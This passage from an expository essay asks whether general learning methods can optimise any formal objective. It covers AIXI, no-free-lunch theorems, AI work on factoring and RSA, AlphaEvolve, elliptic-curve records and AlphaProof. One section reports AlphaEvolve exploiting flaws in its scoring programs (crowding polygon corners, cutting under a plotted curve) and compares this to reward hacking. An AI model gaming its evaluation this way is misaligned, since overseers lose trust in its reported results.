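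The factor $2^l$ is far too large for practical use, but it doesn't depend on the number to be factored. Levin search, which a student could write today, is therefore as fast as the best factoring program anyone will ever discover, up to a constant multiple.

### AIXI and the trouble with starting assumptions

Levin search needs a checker. Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, extends the idea to an agent that acts in an unknown environment and receives rewards, so in theory it covers every task in this form at once. At step $k$ it chooses the action

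$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment. When run on a universal computer $U$, it takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$. AIXI gives every program that fits what has happened so far a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. The rest of the formula selects the action with the highest expected total reward up to the final step $m$, assuming AIXI will also choose the best action at every later step.

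No computer can run AIXI. Calculating the weights requires determining which programs fit, and a program that has produced no output after a trillion steps might still produce some later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine in every case whether a program will ever finish. Even the in-principle claim therefore does not cover AIXI, because no finite amount of computation is enough to run it. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to length $l$ and runs each for at most $t$ steps. It takes on the order of $t\cdot2^l$ steps per decision.

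Even AIXI could not open the 100-digit binary lock quickly. If the code is random, AIXI needs about $2^{99}$ tries on average, like any other method, because more computation doesn't reduce the number of codes it has to try.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter identified a deeper problem with AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's starting assumptions (its prior) depend on the choice of $U$. This hardly matters in the long run for a system that only makes predictions, because it sees the outcome whatever it predicted and can correct a bad start, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter constructed languages whose shortest programs describe worlds in which any departure from some chosen policy, such as sitting still, leads to zero reward for ever. An AIXI built on such a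 language follows the chosen policy as long as it expects at least a small reward from doing so, and it never discovers its mistake because it never tries anything else.

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This was one of the standard arguments for AIXI, but Leike and Hutter also proved that *every* policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer AIXI. A completely general learner with unlimited computation can therefore still fail badly at a formally specified objective if its initial assumptions are bad enough.

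### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a better-known limit on generality. They considered a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and every function $f$ that assigns a score to each candidate. For any two search methods $A$ and $B$ that never test the same candidate twice,

$$\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,A)=\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,B)$$

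where $d_m$ is the list of scores that a method has seen after $m$ tests. Averaged over all possible objectives, every method does equally well.

With three candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible objectives. After testing two candidates, any method has found a 1 on six of the eight objectives. The first score doesn't help choose the second candidate, because each remaining candidate scores 1 on half of the objectives that fit that score. For the same reason, a method that seeks higher scores does no better on average than one that seeks lower ones.

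This average would rule out a general learning method if it described the problems people care about, but it gives every function equal weight, and almost all functions are tables of scores with no pattern. Suppose the candidates are strings of 20 bits and the scores are again 0 or 1. Writing out a whole table takes 1,048,576 bits, and fewer than one function in $2^{100}$ has a description 100 bits shorter than that. Any objective that a person has written down is among these few functions with shorter descriptions. The theorem also counts only tests, as if a program could learn about the objective only by trying candidates, as with the lock. A program that has the definition of the objective can also reason about it.

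The reply is good, and the theorem does little to weaken a claim about goals that people can state. But a short description does not guarantee that a goal is learnable. A 2,048-bit RSA key fits in a few lines of text, and cryptographers chose the factoring problem behind it because they could find no pattern good enough to break it.

### Goals that no algorithm can reach

If "any" is taken literally, the claim is false even with unlimited computation. For example, finding the shortest program that prints a given string of text is a formally specified objective. Some program prints the string, so there must be a shortest one (or several of equal length), but no algorithm can find one for every string.

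To see why, suppose one did. Someone could then use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order, finds the length of the shortest program for each, and prints the first string that needs more than a million bits. That program might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

A learner could still do useful work on this objective, such as producing better compression software. It can look for ever shorter programs and confirm each one by running it. But in general it can't know when to stop, because some of the shorter programs it hasn't ruled out may run for a very long time before printing the string, or may run forever. This limit applies to general methods rather than individual cases. The shortest program for any one string is a fixed piece of text, and somebody might find it and prove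 that it is the shortest.

The same limit applies to equations in whole numbers, even though their solutions are easy to check. Given an equation in several unknowns, such as $x^3+y^3+z^3=42$, anyone can confirm a proposed solution by arithmetic. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Levin search will find a solution if one exists and otherwise run for ever, and in general nobody watching it can tell whether it will stop.

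These cases are consistent with verifier's law, which covers only tasks that are possible to solve, but they rule out the stronger claim that a general method can optimise anything people can define.

### What P versus NP would settle

Factoring is computable, so the question is how fast it can be done. The best-known open problem about speed is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can *check* in polynomial time. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

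If P equals NP, factoring can be done in polynomial time, but a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. One that takes $n^{100}$ steps to factor an $n$-bit number would need about $10^{331}$ steps for a 2,048-bit key, more than trying every possible divisor. A proof that P equals NP might therefore change nothing in practice.

A proof that P and NP differ would show that for some easily checked problems, no program is fast on every case. Factoring might not be one of those problems, so it could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ. If the question is whether a number has a prime factor below some limit, the list of its prime factors is a quickly checked proof of the answer, whether yes or no. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, calls such problems "tricky edge-case problems", and most theorists doubt that they are among the hardest in NP.

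P and NP also classify problems by their hardest cases. Engineers routinely solve very large scheduling and circuit-checking problems of types that are among the hardest in NP, because the cases that come up in practice have structure. An encryption system needs nearly every key its users generate to be hard to break, and a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't guarantee that.

Whether factoring is fast may depend on the kind of machine. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that factors in polynomial time on a quantum computer. Nobody has built a quantum computer that can run it on an RSA key, but the algorithm proves that factoring has exploitable structure.

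### Finding a method instead of guessing

The best reply to the objection about partial credit is that a learner can look for a better factoring algorithm, as mathematicians have, instead of guessing factors.

The obvious way to factor 1,649 is to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on until one divides it exactly. Another is to look for two squares that leave the same remainder on division by 1,649. The square of 41 leaves 32, and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, the numbers 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. So 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The numbers 34 and 1,649 share the factor 17, and 1,649 is 17 × 97.

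This method has partial credit. Each remainder made up only of small primes, as 32 and 200 are, is a countable step forward, and once there are enough of them some combination is sure to produce a square. (The square doesn't always give a factor, but another combination soon will.) The number field sieve, the fastest known method for large numbers on ordinary computers, develops the same idea. The usual estimate of its running time is roughly

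$$\exp\!\left(\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

| Key length | Trying every possible divisor | Number field sieve, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | about $10^{154}$ steps | about $10^{26}$ steps |
| 2,048 bits | about $10^{308}$ steps | about $10^{35}$ steps |

Some factoring algorithms are much faster than brute force, although people sometimes claim otherwise, and this is true even of algorithms that make no random choices and have a fully proven running time. *Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* (2026) builds on methods whose running time grows roughly as the fifth root of the number being factored, while the time for trying divisors grows as its square root.

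A designer could give a learner the same opportunity by changing the objective from "factor this number" to "write a program that factors numbers like this quickly". The new objective has a graded score, because programs can start with ten-digit numbers and move up, and a slightly faster program scores slightly better. But graded scores help only if there is a path of small improvements to follow. People developed the number field sieve by understanding the mathematics. An incomplete sieve factors nothing, and a learner that kept making small improvements to trial division would never arrive at a complete one.

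### What AI systems have done to RSA

Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes this record to coordinating computing capacity, not to a new algorithm. According to Scientific American, RSA keys in use have at least about 2,000 bits.

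Google DeepMind's work on 1,024-bit RSA, announced on 6 November 2026, is a better test of whether AI can find new methods. AI agents, guided by DeepMind researchers and the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, found two weaknesses in this outdated form of the system. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the main figures:

- Forging digital signatures is cheaper than experts had thought. In a simulation on a test key from an earlier academic study, the agents' program matched the earlier result with 3.5 times less computing time. For a harder kind of forgery, DeepMind estimates an improvement of about 1,600 times over the best earlier method, though it calculated this figure and did not measure it.
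- Breaking many keys of the same length is cheaper too. The average cost of each additional 1,024-bit key falls by a factor of about 30.

The agents did this without a checker that rewarded them for nearly correct factors. They improved the methods, as predicted in the reply. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science division, says large steps in this field have usually taken years or decades. It is hard to tell how much the agents contributed to the result, because two of the world's leading experts on factoring guided them.

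The gains are also small compared with the work that remains. On the rough estimate above, a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work to break as a 1,024-bit one, so a 30-fold improvement doesn't make breaking it practical. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind still regards keys of 2,048 bits or more as secure.

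Later that month a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. Six AI-generated papers from Google Research may have fed the rumour. In BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger explains that the papers proved the speed of the existing number field sieve without the unproven assumptions that earlier estimates needed, but did not make it faster.

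AI has made more progress on other problems that cryptographers trusted to be hard. An unreleased Claude model found a new quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, on which some of the intended replacements for RSA depend. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, calls it "a huge development in cryptanalysis", because on a quantum computer its running time grows far more slowly than experts had believed possible. It is not yet useful to attackers, because at real key sizes it is still much slower than existing methods, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Claude is a general-purpose model, so it presumably found the algorithm with mathematical skills learned on other problems. This is strong evidence that a learner can discover methods where guessing is hopeless, but verifier's law describes a different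 route, in which a system improves by practising on the task itself.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. It is assumed to be, mainly because many clever people have tried and failed to find a fast method. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that the formal definitions of security already cover attackers that use AI, as long as the attackers are efficient. It is still unclear whether the assumptions behind particular systems will stay credible as AI gets better at finding attacks.

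On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. Factoring may not be involved. The US National Security Agency, which already knew of the discoveries, issued guidance that week suggesting 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). That would be odd advice if the agency knew of a fast way to factor.

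## AlphaEvolve: search guided by a scoring program

A factoring checker can only mark an answer right or wrong, but in much of mathematics and engineering a program can score how good each attempt is. AlphaEvolve, announced by Google DeepMind in May 2025, works on such problems. The user supplies a scoring program, and a language model rewrites candidate programs to raise the score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the system as applicable to "any problem whose solution can be described as an algorithm, and automatically verified". This comes close to the claim that general learning methods can optimise any formally specified objective given enough resources, although a method can be applicable to a problem without solving it.

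AlphaEvolve had two forerunners at DeepMind. AlphaTensor (2022), which used reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaZero, could only find faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. FunSearch (2023) had a language model rewrite one short function at a time, and typically needed millions of suggestions from the model. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and handles programs of several hundred lines. It has also improved on AlphaTensor at matrix multiplication, finding a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

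Four mathematicians, including Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the fullest public test of AlphaEvolve. They tried it on 67 problems and reported the failures along with the successes in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025).

### How the loop works

Suppose a user wants to connect 50 points with as many links as possible, without creating any triangles or loops of four links. A scoring program can count the links and subtract a penalty for each forbidden shape. A conventional search would start from a random network and add or remove one link at a time, keeping each change that raises the score. It often gets stuck at a mediocre network that no single change can improve.

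AlphaEvolve makes its changes to programs that build networks:

1. The user writes the scoring program, a simple first program, and a description of the problem, which can include advice.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs so far and puts them in a prompt to Gemini, Google's language model.
3. Gemini proposes a modified program.
4. The scoring program runs the new program and grades the network it builds.
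5. AlphaEvolve stores the new program with its score and goes back to step 2.

Asking a language model for a new program takes far more computation than adding a link, so AlphaEvolve tries far fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues think this is often worthwhile because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions. The best network on 50 points has an elegant one, while the many networks where a link-by-link search gets stuck may have none. A search through short programs is therefore likely to avoid many of these.

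When scoring is very fast, though, the conventional method can still do better by testing far more candidates. The team therefore introduced "search mode", in which each program that AlphaEvolve evolves is itself a search procedure. It gets a fixed amount of time, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then start a quick search through millions of candidates. Each new procedure starts from the best object so far, so procedures that explore widely tend to score well early on, and those that make fine adjustments tend to score well later.

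In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write a program that solves the problem at every size $n$. The scoring program tests it at many sizes and averages the scores. The prompt can also include the best solutions for small sizes, which may help Gemini find a pattern that extends to large ones.

The team tried this mode on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an $n$ by $n$ grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. An easy arrangement uses $2n-2$ tiles. When $n$ is a perfect square, the best arrangement uses $n+2\sqrt{n}-3$, which for a grid of side 2,025 means 2,112 tiles instead of 4,048. The team prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every $n$, but the scoring program tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for all perfect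 squares, but its results at other sizes were inconsistent. The loop keeps programs that score well, so it did not select for success at those other sizes, even though the prompt included them.

### Results on the 67 problems

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. The improvements were mostly small. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, where the previous best was 592.

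Some existing records could not be beaten because they were already optimal. For example, the moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A 2024 proof showed that the record shape was the largest possible, and AlphaEvolve found one within 0.02% of its area.

Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that a specialist could probably have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team, who were not specialists in many of the fields, took a day or two per problem and usually needed no more than a few hours to set one up. The computing could also be cheap. For one fairly simple problem in mathematical analysis, the team beat the published record with a few dollars' worth of calls to a small language model. The resources required were therefore modest, at least for problems where a computer can score an attempt quickly.

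The results also show the method's limits. On a question about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 1.1447 to 1.1584, but mathematicians soon raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to those behind the earlier record. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ones.

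A search can keep improving a solution's score without ever showing that the solution is the best possible. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres proves that 593 is possible, but the best proven upper limit is 868, and the true maximum could be anywhere in that range. For an objective like this one, optimising in practice means improving on the best known result.

### Smooth and discrete scores

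Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score changes smoothly, so that a slightly better attempt gets a slightly better score. One of their problems was whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but a pair that almost touches adds no more to it than a pair that is far apart.

The team used the distances instead. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch when their central axes are exactly 2 apart, so the program added up

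$$\sum_{i<j}\,(2-d_{ij})^2$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the axes of cylinders $i$ and $j$, and AlphaEvolve tried to bring the total down to zero. If a change moves two axes from 2.1 apart to 2.05, that pair's contribution falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, and the search has something to follow. Within two hours the total was around $10^{-23}$, close enough for mathematicians to apply known techniques for proving that an exact solution exists nearby. In earlier work by other researchers, one solution took about four months of computing time and another about one month. With eight cylinders AlphaEvolve never got below 0.003, which suggests that eight is impossible.

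The smooth score helps here because moving a cylinder slightly changes the distances only slightly, so a near miss is close to a solution, though this may not hold in other problems. One long-standing problem is to find how many points on a plane, with no three on a line, guarantee that some of them form a convex polygon with $k$ corners. AlphaEvolve searched for 17 such points that contain no convex hexagon, and found an arrangement with only one. Mathematicians had already proved that any 17 such points contain at least one convex hexagon, so this arrangement could not be improved, even though it seemed to be one step from a solution.

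### What a hint is worth

Advice in the prompt made a large difference, most clearly in a run on Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite version of the plane, a grid of $q$ by $q$ points with its own arithmetic. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is to make the set as small as possible.

When $q$ is the square of a prime number, mathematicians know how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points. AlphaEvolve, with no hints, left out only about $q\log q$. The team then reran the experiment and told it that a set of the smaller size was possible, without explaining how to build one. It immediately left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and eventually matched the known result in several ways. For $q=101^2$, ignoring constant factors, $q\log q$ is about 94,000 points and $q^{3/2}$ is about 1,030,000.

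Georgiev and colleagues call the effect curious and do not explain it. The formula may have been a clue, since $q^{3/2}$ suggests a construction that uses the square root of $q$. A stated target may also make the language model abandon an approach it would otherwise have kept refining. Gómez-Serrano has noticed that encouragement such as "You can do this" seems to help too, but he doesn't know why. On an open problem, nobody can say for certain that a better answer exists.

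More specific advice had similar effects:

| Problem | Result without advice | Advice | Result with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$ (score is size squared divided by $n$, lower is better) | no better than the record of 2.6571 | working code for a known construction | 2.6390, a new record |
| Longest list of +1s and −1s in which the terms at positions $d$, $2d$, $3d$ and so on never add up to more than 2 or less than −2, for any $d$ | 200 terms | try lists with a multiplicative pattern | 380 terms (the maximum is 1,160) |

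AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues add that it tends to make as much use of the user's advice as it can while keeping to the general idea. This weakens the case for a general method a little. The scoring program defined each goal completely, which in principle gave the search all the information it needed, but in practice the search's success also depended on what people already knew about good solutions.

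### Loopholes in scoring programs

AlphaEvolve also produced solutions that scored well because of a flaw in the scoring program. The team calls this a "cheating phenomenon". Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, gives a geometric example. The team wanted a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Because computers usually store distances as rounded decimals, the first version of the scoring program accepted distances that were equal to within a small tolerance.

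That made it easy to score well by crowding corners together. If four corners are almost in the same place, they are almost equally far from any corner elsewhere on the polygon, so a polygon made of a few tight clusters could pass the test without helping to answer the question. The team changed the score to divide each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that crowded polygons scored worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which each corner has three others at the same distance from it, as mathematicians had before, but none with four.

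In another case, the search found a flaw even though the team had made it harder to find. The team wanted to know how few triangles a network can contain for each possible density of links. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 lists of numbers, each defining a network, but the prompt didn't mention networks. The scoring program plotted the 100 results as points on a graph, joined them with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below the curve, through values that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and the measured area was smaller than the area under the true curve.

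The team noticed because mathematicians had already worked out the true curve. If the problem had been open, a slightly inflated score could have been mistaken for a discovery until somebody examined it closely.

AlphaEvolve can exploit a flaw in its scoring program without any intention to deceive. The loop tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever scores well, so it will tend to find a flaw if exploiting it is easier than solving the problem. Reinforcement learning creates the same pressure when it trains a model on a faulty reward.

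Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve, and Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns its customers about three risks:

- If the objective is a weighted sum of several scores, AlphaEvolve may raise one of them and neglect the rest. Google suggests lowering the weight of that score, and expects users to need two or three trial runs to get the weights right.
- If breaking a rule only costs points, AlphaEvolve may break it and accept the loss. The remedy is a much larger penalty, or a statement in the problem description that such solutions are invalid whatever they score.
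- AlphaEvolve may find inputs on which the scoring program itself goes wrong, for instance through rounding errors. Users should fix any random elements in the scoring and test the winning program on data that played no part in the search.

Google Cloud also recommends keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see, and running each program twice to check that it gives the same output. A program that finishes within microseconds has probably stored the answer instead of calculating it. These precautions are sensible, but each guards against a trick that somebody has already thought of. Hiding the scoring code would not have been enough in the triangle problem, where AlphaEvolve found the flaw without being told what the problem was. The surest protection is to use exact arithmetic and a score that matches the mathematical definition, but neither is available for many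 engineering problems.

### Uses in industry

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own systems from the start. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May of that year, lists what the company regards as the main results:

- Chips: AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool in the design of Google's TPUs. One circuit it proposed is part of the next generation.
- Power grids: Google had a neural network that calculates how much each power station should generate. After AlphaEvolve improved it, the share of cases in which it found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%.
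- Storage: in Spanner, one of Google's databases, AlphaEvolve reduced by 20% the amount of data the system writes for each amount that users ask it to store.

All of this is the company's own account. It describes successes without giving the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell how often the method works in industry. The examples resemble the mathematical problems because in each case a computer can run a candidate and measure the result. The power grid figure concerns the neural network's calculations, and Google DeepMind does not report that any grid operator has used the network.

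### Elliptic curves: a whole-number score

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2=x^3-2$. Number theorists study its rational points, where $x$ and $y$ are both whole numbers or fractions. For example, (3, 5) is a rational point because $25=27-2$. The line that touches the curve at (3, 5) crosses it again at another rational point, (1.29, 0.383), and drawing more lines in this way produces infinitely many. On this curve, a single starting point leads to all the others, so its *rank* is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

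A program can easily check a claim that a curve has rank at least 30. The searcher supplies the equation and 30 points, and the program confirms that the points are on the curve and independent. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* set this task as a challenge for AI. It rejects approximate values, so the loophole in the polygon problem could not arise.

The search is the hard part, because most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1 and two nearly identical equations can have very different ranks. Changing one number in the equation of a rank-29 curve is therefore not a useful way to look for a curve of rank 30. Curves of high rank tend to have unusually many solutions in the arithmetic of remainders, so a program can discard poor candidates quickly, but this doesn't show how to turn a good curve into a better one.

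| Rank at least | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2006 | Noam Elkies |
| 29 | 2024 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 30 | 20 August 2026 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| 31 | 23 August 2026 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Howell, a cryptographer, used an unreleased version of Claude. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was relatively simple, though both know the field well. The first rank-32 curve followed within two months. In a post on 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) credits the curve to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist.

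The record rose by three in about two months, after rising by only one in the previous 18 years, and AI evidently had a large part in this. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that all the new curves came from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Elkies had found a surface that yields elliptic curves of high rank when sliced in the right way, which gives a search far better odds than picking equations at random. Even so, Li estimates that he and others have gone through about $10^{19}$ curves, and by November they had found three of rank at least 32.

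Since August, Li has found several other surfaces that work about as well, so there are now more places to search. Lewis Combes, one of the discoverers of the third rank-32 curve, had half-expected that the August records were meant to promote an unpublished method of reaching ever higher ranks, but he now sees no sign that anyone has one. Epoch AI had hoped that a solution to its challenge would involve a useful new idea, but on this evidence it didn't. As with the hints to AlphaEvolve, people found a promising place to look and used computers to search it on an enormous scale.

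### How far this is general learning

In Sutton's terms, AlphaEvolve's basic loop is search rather than learning. A general learning method is a training procedure, and the loop leaves Gemini's weights unchanged. All the progress in a run is in the stored programs and the best solution so far, which the loop feeds into later prompts.

This difference affects what carries over from one problem to the next. Training on chess gave AlphaZero a network that could suggest good moves in positions it had never seen. A run of AlphaEvolve produces a solution and some programs, but Gemini is no better at the next problem unless someone puts the useful parts into a new prompt. In the 67-problem study, most of the learning that carried over between problems was done by the people. Their first problem went badly because they had not yet thought of search mode, and they found that their prompts improved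 with practice. Some transfer is possible within a single run, where AlphaEvolve did better when it worked on several related problems at once.

AlphaEvolve's breadth comes from Gemini's training, which included a great deal of mathematics. On some classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve proposed the correct form of the best function within two attempts, apparently because the language model recognised the problem. In another case, it produced a construction very close to a published one that the team had not supplied. Georgiev and colleagues regard this as a great example of finding deep structure, but the published version may have been in Gemini's training data, and the result alone is not enough to tell whether the system discovered the construction or reproduced it.

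AlphaEvolve therefore starts with far more knowledge of mathematics than AlphaZero had of chess. But its designers didn't add that knowledge for these 67 problems, and the same system works on problems involving spheres, polygons and databases once someone has written a scoring program. In that sense it is more general than AlphaZero, which needed a newly trained network for each game.

AlphaEvolve also benefits from better-trained language models. In the team's tests, a small language model needed about twice as many calls as a large one on an easy problem, and could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. FunSearch, by contrast, had gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve has also sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which Google DeepMind says cut the training time by 1%, but this does not train Gemini on the problems AlphaEvolve has solved. A designer could turn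 the loop into a full learning method by training the language model with the scores as rewards. The model could then carry what it learned from one problem to the next, including any habit of exploiting flaws in the scoring.

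## Mathematics: proof checkers and rewards for correct answers

Several companies have trained language models in this way on mathematics, using the results of automatic checks as rewards. Some checks cover every step of a proof, and others only the final answer. Both kinds give an exact goal that takes little computation to evaluate, as in chess, but a proof that almost works gets no reward, as in factoring.

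### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Definitions, theorems and proofs are all pieces of code, and a proof consists of steps called *tactics*. Lean keeps a list of the goals that remain, together with the facts available for proving each one. A tactic can settle a goal, simplify it or split it into several, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. A proof that every whole number from 0 upwards is even or odd might go like this:

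| Step | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| Start | Every number n is even or odd. |
| Take an arbitrary n | n is even or odd. |
| Use induction on n | 0 is even or odd. If k is even or odd, so is k + 1. |
| Observe that 0 is even | If k is even or odd, so is k + 1. |
| Take the two cases separately | If k is even, k + 1 is even or odd. If k is odd, k + 1 is even or odd. |
| Apply the definitions in each case | None |

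If a tactic does not apply, Lean returns an error message. Users can write `sorry` to close a goal without proving it, but a finished proof must not contain `sorry`.

Because Lean checks proofs reliably, trying every possible text would eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. But with an alphabet of 100 characters there are $10^{2000}$ texts of 1,000 characters, so in practice a prover needs a much better way to search.

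### AlphaProof: proving as a game for one player

DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, looks for proofs in much the same way as AlphaZero looks for chess moves. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, set out the rules of the game:

- The state is Lean's current list of goals and available facts.
- A move is a tactic, written as text. There is no fixed list of legal moves, so the network suggests some tactics and Lean rejects those that fail.
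- Each tactic costs one point, so a shorter proof scores higher.
- The network's value estimate is a forecast of the points still to be lost. A value near zero means that the proof is almost finished.

AlphaProof's search differs from AlphaZero's when a tactic splits a goal into several. A chess player needs only one good move in each position, but AlphaProof has to prove every goal that the split produces. It scores a split by its longest branch, so if one half needs three more tactics and the other needs seven, the position is worth −7. It also works on the hardest-looking branch first, because progress on the easier one is useless if the harder one can't be proved.

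DeepMind trained AlphaProof on a very large supply of exercises, because a prover has no opponent and so self-play cannot keep the difficulty at the right level. People had written few problems in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements, often with many versions of the same problem. The translations did not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving. The training system favoured problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed longer searches for problems it had repeatedly failed to solve. Each proof or disproof that AlphaProof found became training data for the network.

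For a very hard problem, AlphaProof adds a second round of training. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and versions with a condition removed. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original together, sometimes for days. The variants supply some of the partial credit that the original lacks, because a proof of an easier variant may contain an idea that also works on the original.

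Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the two programs solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

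The conditions differed from those of the competition. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the programs took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Chen and Jiang estimate that training took tens of thousands of TPU-days. But the time limit hardly matters for the practical claim. With a large but affordable amount of computation, a method designed for board games solved problems that defeat most of the world's best young mathematicians.

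### AlphaProof Nexus on open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions and need only mathematics that Lean's library already covers well. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried open problems instead. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, relies mainly on a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model writes a proof outline with `sorry` marking the gaps, Lean returns any errors, and the model revises the outline until no gaps are left. The full version can also use AlphaProof to fill a gap.

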